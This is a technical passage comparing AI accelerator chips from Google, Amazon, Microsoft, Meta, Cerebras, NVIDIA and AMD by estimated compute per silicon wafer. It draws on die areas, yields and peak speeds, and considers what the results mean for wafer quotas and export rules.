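For the v5p and Trillium, the reticle limit implies at least 38 working packages per wafer, or at least 17 PFLOP/s per wafer for the v5p and 35 for Trillium. The true figures are higher if the dies are smaller than the limit.

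Trillium's die is probably close to the reticle limit. Assuming $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and $400 for the board and power parts, the chip would cost about $1,640 with a die at that limit and about $1,310 with a 500 mm² die. Only the first figure falls within Epoch AI's estimate of $1,600 to $1,900. An error in the memory price would distort Trillium's cost much less than Ironwood's, because Trillium has only 32 GB of memory. A larger allowance for the board could bring the smaller die into Epoch AI's range, but otherwise 35 PFLOP/s per wafer is about right.

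The same method does not narrow down the die size of the v5p, because its 95 GB of memory accounts for about half of its estimated cost. Any die from 450 mm² up to the maximum size fits Epoch AI's cost estimate of $2,300 to $2,900. Those die sizes correspond to 17 to 37 PFLOP/s per wafer.

### TPU 8t and 8i

Google's eighth TPU generation has two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. Published descriptions of the 8t disagree on the number of memory stacks. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes it as one compute die with four memory stacks and an I/O die. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's presentation showed six stacks on the 8t and eight on the 8i.

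Google's specifications show that the 8t has six memory stacks, not four. Gupta and Mugazambi list the 8i with 288 GB of memory and 8,601 GB/s of bandwidth, which is 36 GB and about 1,075 GB/s for each of its eight stacks. They list the 8t with 216 GB and 6,528 GB/s, which is 36 GB and 1,088 GB/s per stack if it has six. With four, each stack would need 54 GB and 1,632 GB/s, far more than the same type of memory provides on the 8i.

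heise online's count of compute dies then needs some caution as well. If the 8t has a single die, it reaches at least 7.3 TFLOP/s per square millimetre in FP8. This is 43% more than Ironwood's highest estimate and more than double its lowest. heise online reports that TSMC "apparently" makes the compute dies on a 2 nm process, but TSMC advertises only about 15% more transistors per area for that generation than for 3 nm. A better design could account for the rest. Six memory stacks in two rows of three would also be 33 mm long, exactly the length of the reticle field, so one very large die would fit the package.

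If the 8t has one die at the reticle limit, a wafer would give at least 38 working chips, or 240 PFLOP/s in FP8, at the usual 70% yield. A large die on a new node may well have a lower yield, and at 50% the figure would be 171 PFLOP/s. If the 8t has two such dies, the minimum would be 120 PFLOP/s at 70% yield.

The 8i has two compute dies and a separate I/O die. Sources also disagree about its speed, this time over the number format. heise online gives 11.6 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for a cluster of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip. Gupta and Mugazambi list the same 10.1 PFLOP/s as the FP4 speed. By their figure, the 8i reaches about 5 PFLOP/s in FP8, and a wafer yields at least 96 PFLOP/s. If heise online's label were correct, the minimum would be 192 PFLOP/s.

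### Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4

Amazon has published less about its chips than Google has. Epoch AI puts Trainium2 at 1.3 PFLOP/s in FP8, about 66% of an H100's speed. Amazon's own figure is the same. May reports in *AWS* that a Trainium2 instance, the 16-chip unit that Amazon rents to customers, delivers 20.8 PFLOP/s, or 1.3 PFLOP/s per chip.

AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists Trainium3 at 2.52 PFLOP/s in FP8, with 144 GB of memory and a 3 nm process. The exact format is MXFP8, in which small blocks of 8-bit numbers share a scaling factor. Tom's Hardware describes two compute dies, each connected to two memory stacks.

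If Trainium3's two dies were at the reticle limit, a wafer would give 19 working packages, so the minimum for Trainium3 is 48 PFLOP/s per wafer. The minimum for Trainium2 is 25 PFLOP/s if it also has two compute dies, and about 50 if it has one. The real figures could be well above these minimums. For example, a wafer would yield 103 PFLOP/s if Trainium3's dies were 450 mm² each. The dies would have to be about 410 mm² or smaller to match the lowest of the three Ironwood estimates, 113 PFLOP/s.

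Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business promising "ten times higher FP4 compute". The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports this as ten times the computing power of Trainium3, without naming the format. Amazon raised the target from six times to ten, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

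Trainium4's gain over Trainium3 will probably be about half as large in FP8 as in FP4. Amazon originally promised at least six times Trainium3's speed in FP4 but three times in FP8. The simplest explanation is that Trainium3 runs FP4 no faster than FP8, while Trainium4 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8. Ten times Trainium3's FP4 speed would then be about 25 PFLOP/s. If Trainium4 still runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, its FP8 speed would be 12.6 PFLOP/s, or five times Trainium3's. Without a die area, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the gain comes from using more silicon.

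### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft disclosed a die area of about 820 mm² for its first AI accelerator, the Maia 100, which is made on a 5 nm process. The chip reaches 0.8 PFLOP/s in BF16, so a wafer yields about 32 PFLOP/s. Its successor, the 3 nm Maia 200, came out in January 2026. Microsoft rates it at more than 10 PFLOP/s in FP4 and more than 5 in FP8. If it has a single compute die, a wafer yields at least 190 PFLOP/s in FP8, slightly more than the highest of the three Ironwood estimates. Microsoft designed the Maia 200 to run models, not to train them, and its peak speed is not a measure of how well it would train one.

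In 2024, Meta disclosed the die area and speed of its second-generation MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). The die measures 421 mm² on a 5 nm process and reaches 0.354 PFLOP/s in INT8 without sparsity. A wafer yields about 88 chips, which together provide 31 PFLOP/s. The chip uses the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops instead of HBM, so it avoids two of the three production bottlenecks. However, it has far too little memory bandwidth to replace a GPU in large training runs.

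OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026. They gave neither the chips' speed nor their die area, so the announcement is not enough to calculate compute per wafer.

### Compute per wafer by chip

The next table summarizes the results. Where it uses the reticle limit as the area, the values in the last two columns are minimums. Speeds are in FP8 unless marked.

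| Chip | Area per compute die, mm² | Basis for the area | TFLOP/s per mm² | PFLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | under 600 | disclosed | over 0.46 (BF16) | over 16 (BF16) |
| TPU v5p | up to 858 | reticle limit | at least 0.53 | at least 17 |
| Trillium | up to 858, probably near it | reticle limit, cost estimates | at least 1.07 | at least 35 |
| Ironwood | 450–700 (two dies) | photographs, cost estimates | 3.3–5.1 | 113–188 |
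| TPU 8t, if one die | up to 858 | reticle limit | at least 7.3 | at least 240 |
| TPU 8i | up to 858 (two dies) | reticle limit | at least 2.9 | at least 96 |
| Trainium2, if two dies | up to 858 (two dies) | reticle limit | at least 0.76 | at least 25 |
| Trainium3 | up to 858 (two dies) | reticle limit | at least 1.5 | at least 48 |
| Maia 100 | 820 | disclosed | 0.98 (BF16) | 32 (BF16) |
| Maia 200, if one die | up to 858 | reticle limit | at least 5.8 | at least 190 |
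| MTIA, second generation | 421 | disclosed | 0.84 (INT8) | 31 (INT8) |

A chip with a higher minimum does not necessarily have more compute per wafer. The 8i's minimum is below Ironwood's range because it is calculated with the largest dies that lithography permits. If the 8i's dies were 450 mm² each, its result would be 206 PFLOP/s, and it would rank above Ironwood. Each minimum would also fall by 29% if the yield were 50% instead of 70%.

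The increase over time is clearer than the ranking of the chips. A wafer of Trillium chips provides about 35 PFLOP/s in BF16, and a wafer of Ironwood chips provides 56 to 94, or 1.6 to 2.7 times as much. The ratio is twice as large in FP8 because Ironwood added a faster 8-bit mode. Part of the increase comes from the move from a 5 nm to a 3 nm process.

### Cerebras and the whole-wafer chip

Cerebras introduced its whole-wafer processor, the WSE-3 (Wafer-Scale Engine 3), in 2024 on a 5 nm process. The chip measures 46,225 mm², about 65% of the wafer's area, because Cerebras cuts a single square from the round wafer. Each wafer yields one chip, so compute per wafer equals the chip's speed.

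Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s, which would be three times the 40 PFLOP/s that a wafer of H100s delivers in BF16. The advertised figure assumes that the chip skips most multiplications by zero. Each of its 900,000 cores can do eight 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle. At about 1.1 GHz, the previous generation's clock speed, the chip's dense speed is 900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.1 billion, or roughly 16 PFLOP/s, about an eighth of the advertised figure.

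In dense 16-bit arithmetic, a wafer made into a WSE-3 has about 40% as much compute as a wafer of H100s and less than half as much as a wafer of Trillium chips. All three are 5 nm designs.

The low result comes from the WSE-3's lower compute density, not from wasted silicon. Cerebras builds about 970,000 cores on each wafer and switches off the defective ones, so a defect disables one core of about 0.05 mm² instead of a whole die. It also loses nothing to saw lanes or to joining dies and HBM in a package. The working chip covers 65% of the wafer, compared with 47% for the working H100s from one wafer. If the WSE-3 had the H100's compute density, it would reach 56 PFLOP/s in BF16, about 40% more than a wafer of H100s.

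The difference comes from how the chips use their area. The WSE-3 has no HBM and keeps its data in 44 GB of SRAM, a fast type of memory built from the same transistors as the logic. This memory and the control circuits and links that each small core needs take up space that a GPU or TPU can use for arithmetic. In return, the cores can access their data much faster than from HBM, and the chip uses no HBM or CoWoS capacity.

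Amazon's newest chip, the Trainium3SR, also has no HBM. Amazon launched it in December 2026 to run trained models. Hardwareluxx attributes 512 GB of SRAM to the chip, but this must be the total for a system of many chips, since a whole Cerebras wafer holds only 44 GB. At Cerebras's density, 512 GB would take about 12 wafers. A quota on logic wafers would count the silicon used for this SRAM but not the HBM in a conventional accelerator.

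## Figures for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs

NVIDIA and AMD publish detailed speeds for their GPUs but disclose die areas inconsistently. NVIDIA gave exact areas for the A100 and H100 but has said only that its newer dies are about as large as lithography allows. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, as for custom chips.

### Peak speeds

All speeds are in PFLOP/s for one accelerator, without sparsity.

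| Chip | Year | Node | Compute dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1 | 0.312 | none | none |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 1 | 0.989 | 1.98 | none |
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| B300 | 2025 | 5 nm | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| MI250X | 2021 | 6 nm | 2 | 0.383 | none | none |
| MI300X | 2023 | 5 nm | 8 | 1.31 | 2.61 | none |
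| MI355X | 2025 | 3 nm | 8 | 2.5 | 5.03 | 10.1 |
| MI455X | 2026 | 2 nm | 8 | 5.03 | 20.1 | 40.3 |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specifications and the MI455X figures from AMD's. The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation. NVIDIA sells the B200 with different power limits. The table shows the faster version from NVIDIA's liquid-cooled racks, while the version in eight-GPU servers reaches 4.5 PFLOP/s in FP8.

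AMD's FP8 speeds can be checked against the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by an AMD engineer, lists 32 active compute units (AMD's name for its repeated processor blocks) on each of the MI355X's eight dies. Each unit does 8,192 FP8 operations per clock cycle, so 256 units at 2.4 GHz reach 5.03 PFLOP/s. The MI300X has 304 units that each do 4,096 operations per cycle, so at 2.1 GHz they reach 2.61 PFLOP/s.

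Epoch AI's table of chip sales lists both units and H100-equivalents, so it can be used to check the figures for older chips. Dividing H100-equivalents by units gives 0.32 for an A100, 0.19 for an MI250X and 1.32 for an MI300X. The A100 and MI250X have no FP8 arithmetic, so their values imply INT8 speeds of 0.62 and 0.38 PFLOP/s.

On the two newest chips, halving the bits gives more than the usual doubling in speed. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and the MI455X is four times as fast. One Rubin is therefore 8.8 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed but only 4.0 by 16-bit speed. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which uses 16-bit speed, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would be inspected. It would take four Rubins to exceed that threshold, or two if the treaty used 8-bit speed. The US export score, TPP, now also depends on the format. Rubin scores 140,000 in FP8 or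 FP4 and 64,000 in BF16, and the export rules use the highest score.

### Dense and sparse figures

NVIDIA's specifications list Rubin's FP4 speed as 35 PFLOP/s for training and 50 PFLOP/s for inference (running finished models). Footnotes mark the training figure as dense and the inference figure as sparse. Both figures use NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. The FP8 and BF16 speeds are dense.

The extra speed for inference comes from skipping small numbers. In a step called attention, a language model multiplies two matrices to score each piece of text against all the others, then multiplies the scores by a third matrix. According to NVIDIA's description of the Rubin architecture, the chip does the first multiplication in full. It can then compress the scores by keeping at most two of every four neighbouring values and recording their positions, so that later steps work on less data.

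The H100's sparse mode relies on zeros in the model's weights, while this method also works on numbers that the chip calculates as it runs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that operators turn the feature on for inference with a software flag. NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes and that accuracy holds up on the benchmarks it ran. Even if that is right, 50 PFLOP/s is a rate for work in which the chip can skip many numbers, and it doesn't belong in a comparison of training hardware.

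Halving the sparse speed gives the right dense speed for the H100 but not for Rubin. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives Rubin's dense speed as 25 PFLOP/s, half its sparse speed of 50, but NVIDIA specifies 35.

Some comparisons mix dense and sparse figures. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) describes Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell for inference, at 50 PFLOP/s against 10. The 10 is Blackwell's dense speed, but NVIDIA launched the Blackwell B200 with a sparse figure of 20 PFLOP/s. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast if both figures are sparse and 3.5 times as fast if both are dense.

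XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* makes the same kind of comparison between Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s and the MI455X's 40.26. AMD lists separate sparse speeds only for 16-bit formats and INT8, which implies that its FP4 figure is dense. With dense figures for both chips, the MI455X is 15% faster than Rubin in FP4 instead of 19% slower.

### The MI300X worked through

The MI300X splits its arithmetic across eight compute dies of 110 mm² each. Tom's Hardware gives this die area for both the MI300X and the MI355X. According to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, TSMC attaches the MI300X's compute dies to the I/O dies below by hybrid bonding, which connects two pieces of silicon directly.

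The table shows the calculation for the MI300X's compute dies next to the H100's. The first MI300X column uses the standard yield of 70%, and the second uses 85%, the top of Epoch AI's range.

| Step | MI300X, 70% yield | MI300X, 85% yield | H100, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 554 | 554 | 60 |
| Share of the wafer in whole dies | 86% | 86% | 69% |
| Dies that pass testing | 388 | 471 | 42 |
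| Sets of compute dies | 48.5 | 58.9 | 42 |
| Working packages (97%) | 47.0 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| PFLOP/s per wafer, FP8 | 123 | 149 | 81 |

The higher yield is more realistic for such small dies. With the defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre assumed earlier, 90% of 110 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 44% of dies the size of the H100's. AMD also builds 40 compute units on each die and enables 38, so it can use many of the dies that have defects.

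At 85% yield, a wafer of MI300X compute dies has 1.85 times as much compute as a wafer of H100s. Three factors multiply to give this result:

- Each square millimetre of compute die is 1.22 times as fast, partly because the I/O dies hold the links and some of the cache.
- Small dies fit the round wafer better, so whole dies cover 1.25 times as much of it.
- The yield is 1.21 times as high.

The second factor is probably a little too large. It would be about 1.12 if we counted 67 H100 dies per wafer, which the best grid layout fits, instead of 60. Sawing also wastes proportionally more area for small dies. If the lanes between dies are 0.1 mm wide, they add about 2% to the area needed for each MI300X die and 0.7% for each H100 die.

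However, the MI300X needs more assembly. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes AMD's strategy as moving risk from chip yields to packaging yields. If each of the eight bonds between a compute die and an I/O die succeeded 99% of the time, and one failure ruined the package, only 92% of packages would survive bonding, and compute per wafer would fall from 149 to 138 PFLOP/s. A success rate of 97.6% per bond would cancel the whole benefit of the higher die yield. AMD tests dies before it stacks them, but it can't recover a good die from a bad stack. Epoch AI's range of 95–99% for packaging yield suggests that bonding losses are small.

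### Counting the I/O dies

TSMC makes the MI300X's I/O dies on its 6 nm process, a refinement of the 7 nm generation. Their size is less certain than that of the compute dies. Each I/O die carries two compute dies, so it must be at least 220 mm², and outside estimates put it near 370 mm². The calculation assumes that 70% of the I/O dies and 85% of the compute dies work.

| Silicon counted | Accelerators per wafer | PFLOP/s per wafer, FP8 |
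|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 57.1 | 149 |
| All logic dies, I/O dies of 220 mm² | 25.1 | 66 |
| All logic dies, I/O dies of 370 mm² | 17.5 | 46 |

The H100 provides 81 PFLOP/s per wafer in every case. The MI300X provides far more than the H100 under a cap on 5 nm and newer wafers, but only 57% to 81% as much under a cap on 16 nm and newer wafers. Its performance density also falls below the H100's under US export rules, which count the I/O dies. With 370 mm² I/O dies, the density is 8.9, compared with 23.8 for the compute dies alone and 19.4 for the H100.

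A cap that counted all these wafers equally would penalize the MI300X too heavily, because much of its silicon is made on the cheaper 6 nm process. A regulator could avoid this by weighting wafers by node, though this would make the rule more complicated.

The MI355X has the same number and size of compute dies as the MI300X but uses a 3 nm process for them. It has 16% fewer active compute units, but each does twice as much FP8 work per cycle and the clock is 14% faster, so its FP8 throughput is 1.9 times as high. Because the dies have the same area, compute per wafer is also 1.9 times as high, at 287 PFLOP/s with 85% yield.

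AMD replaced the MI300X's four I/O dies with two larger ones in the MI355X, still on the 6 nm process. Each I/O die carries four compute dies, so its area must be between 440 mm² and the reticle limit of 858 mm². Counting the I/O dies reduces the MI355X's result to between 72 and 121 PFLOP/s per wafer.

### Compute per chip and compute per wafer

A chip's speed is a poor guide to how much compute a wafer provides. The Blackwell B200 reaches 5 PFLOP/s in FP8, 2.5 times as much as an H100, but it has two dies, each about the size of the H100's.

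If NVIDIA had joined two H100 dies in one package, the new chip would be twice as fast, at 3.96 PFLOP/s. A wafer would yield half as many chips, about 20 instead of 41, so its total compute would still be 81 PFLOP/s. Only the B200's faster dies, each 1.26 times as fast as an H100 die, can raise compute per wafer.

NVIDIA has not published the area of the Blackwell die. If both dies in a package are at the reticle limit, a wafer yields 19 working packages, or 95 PFLOP/s. If each die is the size of the H100's, 814 mm², the wafer yields 102 PFLOP/s. The true area is unlikely to be much smaller. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, or 104 billion per die, compared with 80 billion for the H100. At the H100's transistor density, a Blackwell die would measure about 1,060 mm², which is more than lithography allows. NVIDIA therefore had to pack transistors more tightly and still had good reason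 to use the full reticle field.

If Blackwell's CoWoS-L packaging yield is 93% instead of 97%, the minimum falls from 95 to 91 PFLOP/s per wafer. The B300 has the same FP8 speed as the B200, so its result is the same. Its dense FP4 speed is 50% higher, which would affect the result only in a comparison based on 4-bit arithmetic.

The next table compares each chip with the H100 in FP8, at 70% die yield and counting compute dies only.

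| Chip | Speed per chip, relative to H100 | Compute per wafer, relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.5 | at least 1.2 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | at least 4.1 |
| MI300X | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MI355X | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| MI455X | 10.2 | at least 5.7 |

The B200 and MI355X have nearly the same speed per chip, but a wafer of MI355X compute dies provides up to 2.5 times as much compute as a wafer of B200 dies. The B200 uses up to 1,716 mm² of 5 nm silicon for its 5 PFLOP/s, while the MI355X uses 880 mm² of 3 nm silicon. Counting the I/O dies narrows the gap and may eliminate it, because the MI355X then provides 72 to 121 PFLOP/s per wafer and the B200 still provides at least 95.

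### Rubin and the MI455X

In late October 2026, NVIDIA listed its Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs, as "Available Now" and reported that server makers were shipping Rubin systems.

The availability of the MI455X is less certain, because reports establish its launch and the start of production but not that customers have received chips. AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date, and ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reports that AMD put Helios, the rack built around the chip, into production at the same time. XPU.pub expected deliveries before the end of September. ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) still described Helios as a system that AMD expected to ship.

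Neither company has published die areas. NVIDIA describes Rubin as two "reticle limited" compute dies, and HWCooling's figure of around 800 mm² per die is an estimate based on that limit. A wafer yields 19 packages and 333 PFLOP/s in FP8 at 858 mm² per die, or about 362 PFLOP/s at 800 mm².

Rubin raised compute per wafer over Blackwell as much as it raised compute per chip, unlike the step from the H100 to the B200. Blackwell and Rubin both have two dies of about the maximum size, so Rubin's FP8 speed, 3.5 times Blackwell's, gives the same increase per wafer. NVIDIA's architecture description lists 896 tensor cores, up from 640 in Blackwell, and each does twice as much work per clock cycle. A pseudonymous Korean analysis, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, gives a clock speed of 2.38 GHz, up from 1.90. These three gains multiply to 3.5. In BF16, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell.

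Moving other circuits off the compute dies may have freed some of the space for the extra tensor cores. According to the valley.town analysis, Rubin's links to other chips now sit on separate chiplets. NVIDIA's specifications indirectly support this. They list 12 NVIDIA and HBM4 chips per GPU, of which eight are memory stacks and two are compute dies, leaving two others. If those two were 100 mm² each, came from the same wafers and had a 90% yield, Rubin's compute per wafer would fall by about 7%.

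The MI455X is harder to assess because it has three types of logic die. AMD's white paper on the chip's design lists eight compute dies made on a 2 nm process, plus two fabric and cache dies and two I/O dies made on a 3 nm process. The fabric and cache dies connect the compute dies to each other and to memory. According to ServeTheHome, AMD is not disclosing the size of any of these dies.

AMD's die stacking does limit the area of each compute die. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that four compute dies sit on top of each fabric and cache die. The lower die cannot exceed the reticle limit of 858 mm², so each compute die measures at most 214 mm² if none overhang it. A 2 nm wafer then holds at least 271 compute dies, enough for 23 working packages and 463 PFLOP/s in FP8. If the compute dies were still 110 mm², as in the previous two generations,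 the total would be about 950 PFLOP/s. A new process may also have a lower yield, and at 50% the minimum would fall to 331 PFLOP/s.

AMD's choice of process nodes could affect which dies a wafer cap counts. The MI355X's large lower dies use a 6 nm process, so a quota on 5 nm and newer wafers would not count them. The MI455X's lower dies use a 3 nm process, so the same quota would count them. If they are at the reticle limit, counting them would reduce the MI455X's figure from 463 to about 210 PFLOP/s per wafer, and counting its two I/O dies would reduce it further. A quota that covered only 2 nm wafers would not count the MI455X's lower dies or I/O dies.

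### Compute per wafer by GPU

The next table has the same columns as the table of custom chips. It counts compute dies only and assumes a die yield of 70%. Where the basis is a limit on the area, the last two columns are minimums. Speeds are in FP8 unless marked otherwise.

| Chip | Area per compute die, mm² | Basis for the area | TFLOP/s per mm² | PFLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 826 | disclosed | 0.38 (BF16) | 12.5 (BF16) |
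| H100 | 814 | disclosed | 2.43 | 81 |
| B200, B300 | up to 858 (two dies) | reticle limit | at least 2.9 | at least 95 |
| Rubin | up to 858 (two dies) | reticle limit | at least 10.2 | at least 333 |
| MI250X | about 720–770 (two dies) | outside estimates | 0.25–0.27 (BF16) | 8–9 (BF16) |
| MI300X | 110 (eight dies) | reported from AMD's talk | 2.97 | 123 |
| MI355X | 110 (eight dies) | reported from AMD's talk | 5.7 | 237 |
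| MI455X | up to 214 (eight dies) | reticle limit of the die below | at least 11.7 | at least 463 |

The H100, MI300X and MI355X results are the most reliable because their areas are known, so the main uncertainty is yield. A yield of 85% would raise the MI300X's figure to 149 and the MI355X's to 287. The MI250X estimates are the weakest, but its compute per wafer is clearly low. AMD designed it largely for scientific simulations in 64-bit arithmetic, and even two dies of 720 mm² reach only 0.38 PFLOP/s in BF16.

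The ranking also depends on the number format. In BF16, a wafer yields about 40 PFLOP/s when made into H100s, 61 for MI300Xs and 118 for MI355Xs. It yields at least 48 for B200s, 76 for Rubins and 116 for MI455Xs. Rubin's minimum is 40% above the MI355X's result in FP8 but 36% below it in BF16. To close the BF16 gap, Rubin's dies would have to be much smaller than NVIDIA's description implies. A developer would therefore get more peak compute from a wafer of MI355X compute dies when training in a 16-bit format, and from a wafer of Rubins when training in FP8.

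## Custom chips and GPUs compared on the same process node

Among the main AI chips of 2025, a wafer of Google's Ironwood TPUs yields 113–188 PFLOP/s in FP8, 1.1 to 2.0 times the 95–102 PFLOP/s from a wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell B200s. But TSMC makes Ironwood on a 3 nm process and Blackwell on a 5 nm one, so part of the difference comes from the manufacturing process. These figures alone therefore don't confirm the common assumption that chips designed only for AI get more computing power from a wafer than GPUs do.

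Comparing chips from the same node family removes most of that effect. The table below does this with the per-wafer results from the two previous sections. The 7 nm chips have no FP8 arithmetic, so their row uses BF16. Every ratio assumes a 70% die yield for both chips, so the ranges reflect only uncertainty in die area.

| Node and format | Custom chip | PFLOP/s per wafer | Ratio to NVIDIA | Ratio to AMD |
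|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, BF16 | TPU v4 | over 16 | over 1.3 (A100) | over 1.8 (MI250X) |
| 5 nm, FP8 | TPU v5p | 17–37 | 0.22–0.46 (H100) | 0.14–0.30 (MI300X) |
| 5 nm, FP8 | Trillium | 35–66 | 0.43–0.82 (H100) | 0.28–0.54 (MI300X) |
| 5 nm, FP8 | Trainium2 | at least 25 | at least 0.31 (H100) | at least 0.20 (MI300X) |
| 3 nm, FP8 | Ironwood | 113–188 | 0.31–0.56 (Rubin) | 0.48–0.79 (MI355X) |
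| 3 nm, FP8 | Trainium3 | at least 48 | at least 0.13 (Rubin) | at least 0.20 (MI355X) |
| 3 nm (disputed), FP8 | TPU 8t, if one die | at least 240 | at least 0.66 (Rubin) | at least 1.0 (MI355X) |

The TPU v4 is the only custom chip in the table with a clear lead over both GPUs on its node. On the newer nodes, every custom chip whose die area is known within a reasonable range falls behind. The table gives only minimum ratios for the TPU 8t and Amazon's chips, so their true ratios could be higher.

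### 7 nm: TPU v4, A100 and MI250X

The TPU v4 leads the A100 by at least 30% in BF16, the format developers used to train models on both chips. Google has said only that the v4's die is smaller than 600 mm², so the lead could be larger.

The v4's per-wafer advantage in BF16 disappears in 8-bit integers (INT8). Epoch AI's sales table lists the v4 at 0.14 H100-equivalents and the A100 at 0.32, because the A100 runs twice as fast in INT8 as in BF16 and the v4 does not. A wafer of A100s provides 25 PFLOP/s in INT8, which the v4 could match only if its die were smaller than about 410 mm². INT8 is used to run finished models, so the BF16 result is the relevant one for training.

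Beating the MI250X says little about GPUs built for AI, because AMD aimed that chip mainly at scientific simulations.

### 5 nm: H100, B200 and MI300X against four custom chips

The cleanest comparison on any node is between Microsoft's Maia 100 and NVIDIA's H100, because both companies have disclosed their chip's die area and TSMC makes both chips on 5 nm processes. A wafer of Maia 100s provides 32 PFLOP/s in BF16, about 80% of the 40 PFLOP/s from a wafer of H100s.

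The TPU v5p came out a year after the H100 and provides less than half as much FP8 compute per wafer, even if its die is only 450 mm². The gap is narrower in BF16 because the H100's throughput halves and the v5p's does not. In that format, the v5p provides 0.43 to 0.93 times as much compute per wafer as the H100.

Whether Trillium or the H100 provides more compute per wafer could depend on the number format. The table's upper figure of 66 PFLOP/s for Trillium assumes a 500 mm² die, which fits Epoch AI's cost estimate less well than a die at the reticle limit. With the larger die, Trillium provides 43% as much compute per wafer as the H100 in FP8 and 87% as much in BF16. With the smaller die, it would lead the H100 in BF16 by about 60%. A developer who trains in BF16 therefore has no strong reason to think that either chip uses the wafer better.

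Trainium2 has no published die area. Its compute silicon would have to total about 600 mm² or less, whether in one die or two, to match the H100's compute per wafer.

The custom chips compare less favorably with newer GPUs than with the H100. Their ratios are 15–21% lower against the B200 and about a third lower against the MI300X.

### 3 nm: Rubin and MI355X against Ironwood, Trainium3 and TPU 8t

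Ironwood provides at most 56% as much FP8 compute per wafer as Rubin. Rubin is a year newer, but the MI355X came out in the same year as Ironwood and still provides at least 26% more FP8 compute per wafer.

Ironwood and Rubin provide similar BF16 compute per wafer. A wafer of Ironwoods provides 56–94 PFLOP/s and a wafer of Rubins 76–83, so the ratio of Ironwood to Rubin is between 0.68 and 1.24. The middle of Ironwood's range is about equal to Rubin's minimum. Rubin's lead in FP8 comes from its much faster 8-bit mode.

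The MI355X leads Ironwood in both formats only if a regulator ignores the MI355X's I/O dies. If those dies are counted, the MI355X falls to 72–121 PFLOP/s per wafer in FP8, and Ironwood probably leads.

Trainium3 would need dies of about 210 mm² each to match the MI355X and about 155 mm² to match Rubin. Both sizes are possible in theory, but they would be very small for dies that must each connect to two memory stacks.

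The TPU 8t is the custom chip most likely to rival Rubin, but sources disagree about its node. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts it on TSMC's N3 family, while heise online tentatively reported a 2 nm process. The table lists the chip at 3 nm because the Tom's Hardware report is firmer.

Tom's Hardware also says that the new TPUs still trail NVIDIA and AMD in raw specifications. This is true per chip, since Rubin reaches 35 PFLOP/s in FP4, 2.8 times the 8t's 12.6. But Rubin has two compute dies and the 8t seems to have one, so each Rubin die reaches 17.5 PFLOP/s, only 1.4 times the 8t's figure. The ratio is the same in FP8, which is the safer basis for comparing training performance. ServeTheHome (2026) reported from Google's presentation that not all functions on the 8t map to FP4.

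If both companies use the full reticle field, a wafer of 8ts provides 72% as much compute as a wafer of Rubins. The 8t would match Rubin's compute per wafer if its die were about 655 mm². A die 33 mm long, the length of its row of three memory stacks, would need to be about 20 mm wide to have that area. Nothing published rules this out. If the 8t has two compute dies instead of one, its minimum compute per wafer falls to about a third of Rubin's. If TSMC makes the 8t on a 2 nm process, the fair comparison is with AMD's MI455X, whose minimum is 463 PFLOP/s per wafer.

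### Price per chip and compute per wafer

Custom chips' reputation for efficiency probably comes partly from their lower price. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood, or $5,100 per H100-equivalent. Its sales table lists a B200 at $37,000, or $14,600 per H100-equivalent. Production costs are much closer, at about $2,200 per H100-equivalent for Ironwood and $2,500 for the B200, so most of the price difference is margin. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60% and assumes 75–80% for NVIDIA. These figures exclude what Google spends on its own design work.

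SemiAnalysis's measurements of running costs fit this explanation. When generating text at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, Ironwood cost about $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $0.22 for the B200 and $0.28 for the B300. Ironwood had lower throughput across much of the range of speeds tested, but its lower hourly cost made up for it.

A wafer cap would change what buyers pay for, because a maker that lowers a chip's price by accepting a smaller margin doesn't reduce how much of the wafer quota the chip uses.

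### Average compute per wafer by designer

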